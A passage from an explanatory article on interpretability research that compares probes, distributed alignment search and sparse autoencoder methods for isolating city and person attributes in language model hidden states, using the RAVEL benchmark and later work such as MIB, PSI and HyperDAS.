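| Language | 60% | 48 / 45 | 74 / 36 | 52 / 86 |
| Latitude | 18% | 48 / 58 | 63 / 53 | 48 / 91 |
| Longitude | 13% | 54 / 38 | 57 / 50 | 46 / 93 |

The continent is the easiest attribute to read, but swapping the probe's directions changes the model's answer only 21% of the time. Multi-task DAS changes it in 69% of cases and leaves 92% of the other answers unchanged. For the remaining attributes, swapping the probe's directions affects the answer about half the time but also disturbs many answers about other attributes.

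Part of the gap may come from how the experiment was set up. Huang and colleagues measured classifier accuracy in layer 7 but swapped city vectors in layer 16. They also swapped different numbers of directions. The probe's best results for easily read attributes usually came from 32 or 128 directions, while DAS often did best with 512 or 2,048, and swapping more directions changes more answers. The number of directions can't explain the whole gap, though, since multi-task DAS also did well with about 4% of the dimensions.

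DAS also has the advantage of being trained on the same kind of swap that the test uses. Liu and Chen showed with their planted routes that directions trained to produce an answer can do so through a route the model doesn't normally use. DAS could therefore outperform a probe without finding the directions the model relies on, even when the test uses new cities to rule out memorised pairs.

Swapping the part of a hidden state that lies along a probe's direction can change other attributes, even if the probe computes its attribute exactly as the model does. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, *x* and *y*, and the model computes the continent from *x* − *y* and the language from *y*. The probe's direction for continent is then (1, −1), so changing the continent along it also changes *y*, which the model uses to compute the language.

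| | Vector | *x* − *y* (Europe 2, Asia 0) | *y* (French 1, Japanese 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | (3, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Tokyo | (2, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Paris after a swap along (1, −1) | (2, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Paris after a swap along (3, −1) | (1.8, 1.4) | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The perfect probe for the continent is *x* − *y*, but a swap along its direction, (1, −1), turns Paris completely into Tokyo, changing the language as well as the continent. A swap along (3, −1) works better, leaving the continent closer to Asia and the language closer to French. But 3*x* − *y* would be a worse probe for the continent, because its value also depends on the language.

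This kind of overlap can explain why a probe isolates an attribute poorly, but not why its Cause score for the continent is 21%. If Llama-2-7B used only the probe's directions to determine the continent, swapping them would change nearly every answer. The model must rely largely on information outside those directions, even though the probe predicts the continent almost perfectly.

Probes can also do nearly as well as intervention-trained directions. For the gender of new Nobel laureates, the probe has a Cause score of 71% and an Isolation score of 95%, compared with 78% and 93% for multi-task DAS. For their field, the probe scores 54% and 83%, compared with 58% and 87%. Training on interventions helps much less if it ignores side effects, as it does in plain DAS. Averaged over all the laureates' attributes, the probe and plain DAS both have a Disentangle score of 56%.

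Low classifier accuracy is a poor predictor of whether a swap will work. The classifier gets only 18% of latitudes right, but multi-task DAS transfers them in 48% of cases. To read a latitude, the classifier must map each pattern to the right number, whereas a swap copies the pattern from another city's vector and the model decodes it.

By contrast, no method transferred more than 2.3% of birth years between new laureates, although Heinzerling and Inui could predict birth years well from the hidden states of Llama-2-13B. One reason is that scoring required an exact match, so an answer that moved most of the way to the other person's birth year still counted as a failure. But swapping principal components replaced so much of the vector that it disturbed 69% of the answers about other attributes, and it still transferred only 2.3% of birth years. The model may therefore get birth years partly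 from elsewhere, such as earlier tokens in the name.

Probe results can also easily be misleading, as the classifier's results for birth year show. It was right for 100% of the laureates in its training data when they appeared in new sentences, but for 1% of laureates it wasn't trained on. For those in the training data, it only had to memorize which year goes with which vector.

### Attributes that follow from one another

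Some attributes are harder to separate than others. With plain DAS, changing almost any attribute of a city also affects its continent and time zone. Swapping the continent directions changes the time zone in 62% of tests. This is partly because time zone labels such as "Asia/Shanghai" start with a continent. Multi-task DAS removes most of these side effects and can separate language from continent. Country and language remain entangled, as do latitude and longitude. All five methods that Huang and colleagues trained with labels or interventions have trouble separating the same pairs, so the difficulty probably lies in the model.

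A city's latitude is little help in predicting its longitude, but both are numbers in a similar range, and the model may encode them in a similar way. Country and language are strongly associated in the world, although neither strictly determines the other.

A city's country determines its continent. If an edit moves Paris to Japan, the model should then place Paris in Asia, but RAVEL counts this as an isolation error. A test of whether the model uses Karl Popper's encoded birth year would instead require other answers to change when they follow from the edited year.

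A model might store both a city's country and its continent at the city's name, in which case changing only the country would leave the continent as it was. Or it might work out the continent from the country when the prompt asks for it, in which case both answers would change. That would produce a low Isolation score, but so could a shared encoding of the two attributes. A high score is more informative, because an edited model that places Paris in Japan and also in Europe can't be deriving the continent from the edited country alone.

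A city's country determines its continent, but changing Paris's continent to Asia doesn't determine its new country. Multi-task DAS isolates the continent better than the country, scoring 92% for continent and 83% for country. This gap would be expected if some of the errors are correct inferences from the new country, but the overlap between country and language could also cause it.

Attributes become easier to separate in later layers. For a city's country, multi-task DAS finds directions with a fairly high Cause score from layer 8 onwards, but isolation rises from 0.5 in layer 8 to 0.8 in layer 16. Before layer 8, the directions it finds do not work for new cities. Plain DAS can still change the language and time zone in layer 16 about three quarters of the time, so it seems unlikely that isolation rises mainly because the model has already read the other attributes by then and a swap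 can no longer affect them.

### Editing one number and moving another

Heinzerling and Inui found similar side effects when they shifted hidden states along directions for birth year, population and other numeric attributes. For each direction, they also asked the model for attributes they had not meant to change. In Llama-2-13B, the size of a birth-year edit has a rank correlation of 0.84 with the birth year the model gives and 0.68 with the year of death it gives.

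Some side effects are reasonable, since somebody born 50 years later should usually die later too. Places at high elevations also tend to have smaller populations, and northern latitudes are more populous. But side effects are common across all the tested combinations, including those of attributes with no obvious connection. The average correlation is 0.58 for unintended attributes, compared with 0.85 for intended ones. In Llama-2-7B, the averages are 0.53 and 0.65, so its directions are hardly specific to one attribute.

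Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model has a general scale from small to large numbers, which it converts into a year or a population depending on the question. The larger model may combine such a scale with directions for particular attributes. The most direct support for a general scale comes from adding an attribute's direction to the vector of something that lacks that attribute. A town has no birth year, so if adding a birth-year direction to its vector raises the population the model gives, the direction must encode something more general than birth years.

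A rank correlation does not measure the size of a side effect. If an edit moves a person's birth year by 40 years and their death year by two, both can have a correlation of 1, as long as each answer rises steadily. The published averages therefore show that side effects are consistent, but not that they are as large as the intended changes. It is also unclear whether a general scale would work in absolute or relative terms, for example whether an edit that adds 100 years to a date would also add 100 metres to an elevation.

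### Newer models and methods

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included RAVEL's questions about the continent, country and language of cities in *MIB*, a broader benchmark for interpretability methods. The answer should change in half of the test pairs, where the question is about the attribute being swapped, and stay the same in the rest, where it is about another attribute. The score is the share of correct answers.

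Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, added two comparisons, a swap along random directions and their own method, PSI. PSI trains a subspace so that a swap carries over the model's own probabilities for a list of possible answers. Unlike DAS, it needs no labels with the correct answers. The table shows each method's score in its best layer.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B: continent, country, language | Llama-3.1-8B: continent, country, language |
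| --- | --- | --- |
| Random directions | 62%, 51%, 55% | 62%, 51%, 57% |
| Whole vector | 62%, 57%, 56% | 62%, 53%, 57% |
| Neuron mask | 71%, 65%, 58% | 80%, 59%, 64% |
| Mask on sparse autoencoder features | 72%, 56%, 59% | 72%, 57%, 57% |
| PSI | 80%, 60%, 64% | 77%, 63%, 67% |
| DAS | 85%, 67%, 70% | 83%, 64%, 70% |

Random directions exceed 50% for continents, probably because two cities are often on the same continent, so an unchanged answer is already right. DAS is again the best method, and its 85% for continents is well above that baseline. Its 67% for countries is less impressive. It could mean that a swap changes the country in only 34% of cases and never disturbs another answer, or that it changes the country in 67% of cases and leaves other answers undisturbed in 67%. Sparse autoencoder features are at most one percentage point better than individual neurons, and often worse.

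PSI does worse than DAS on all six measures, perhaps because the model's own probabilities are a poor target here. The list of possible answers combines the values of all three attributes, and for continents the model ranked the correct value first on only 44% of prompts.

*SAEBench* (2025) adapts RAVEL to sparse autoencoders by training a mask that selects which features to move from Tokyo to Paris, so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. *AdaptiveK* (2025), which introduces a new type of sparse autoencoder, reports a Cause score of 0.6, about twice that of other autoencoders with similarly few active features, and an Isolation score of 0.65, for an average of only 0.63.

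The original test is also limited because it swaps only the last token of a name. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to choose both the tokens and the directions from a description such as "the country of a city". With 128 directions in Llama-3-8B, this method achieved the best results on RAVEL at the time.

A network this flexible can also find shortcuts. If it receives both the attribute to be changed and the question in the prompt, it can leave the hidden state alone whenever the question is about a different attribute. It would then appear to isolate attributes perfectly even if they were completely entangled. Sun and colleagues mask the prompt to prevent this, and they acknowledge the wider concern that a powerful method may add information to a model instead of finding what is there.

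Even a subspace that appears specific to one attribute may not encode the whole attribute. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) used multi-task DAS to train a subspace for the language of cities in Llama-3.1-8B. On held-out pairs, swaps gave the expected result only 14.3% of the time. To find where swaps worked, the researchers connected two cities if swaps between them succeeded in both directions, then looked for densely connected groups.

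Li and colleagues found one group of mostly English-speaking cities and one of mostly Spanish-speaking cities. About 98% of swaps within each group gave the expected answer, but swaps outside these groups rarely did. Swapping the language of two English-speaking cities should leave the answer unchanged, though, so success within a group is weak evidence that the subspace carries the language. Li and colleagues conclude that the training partly isolated the attribute by reducing it to a few coarse clusters. The subspace distinguishes the English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities from the rest, but swaps can't reliably change a city's language from one to another.
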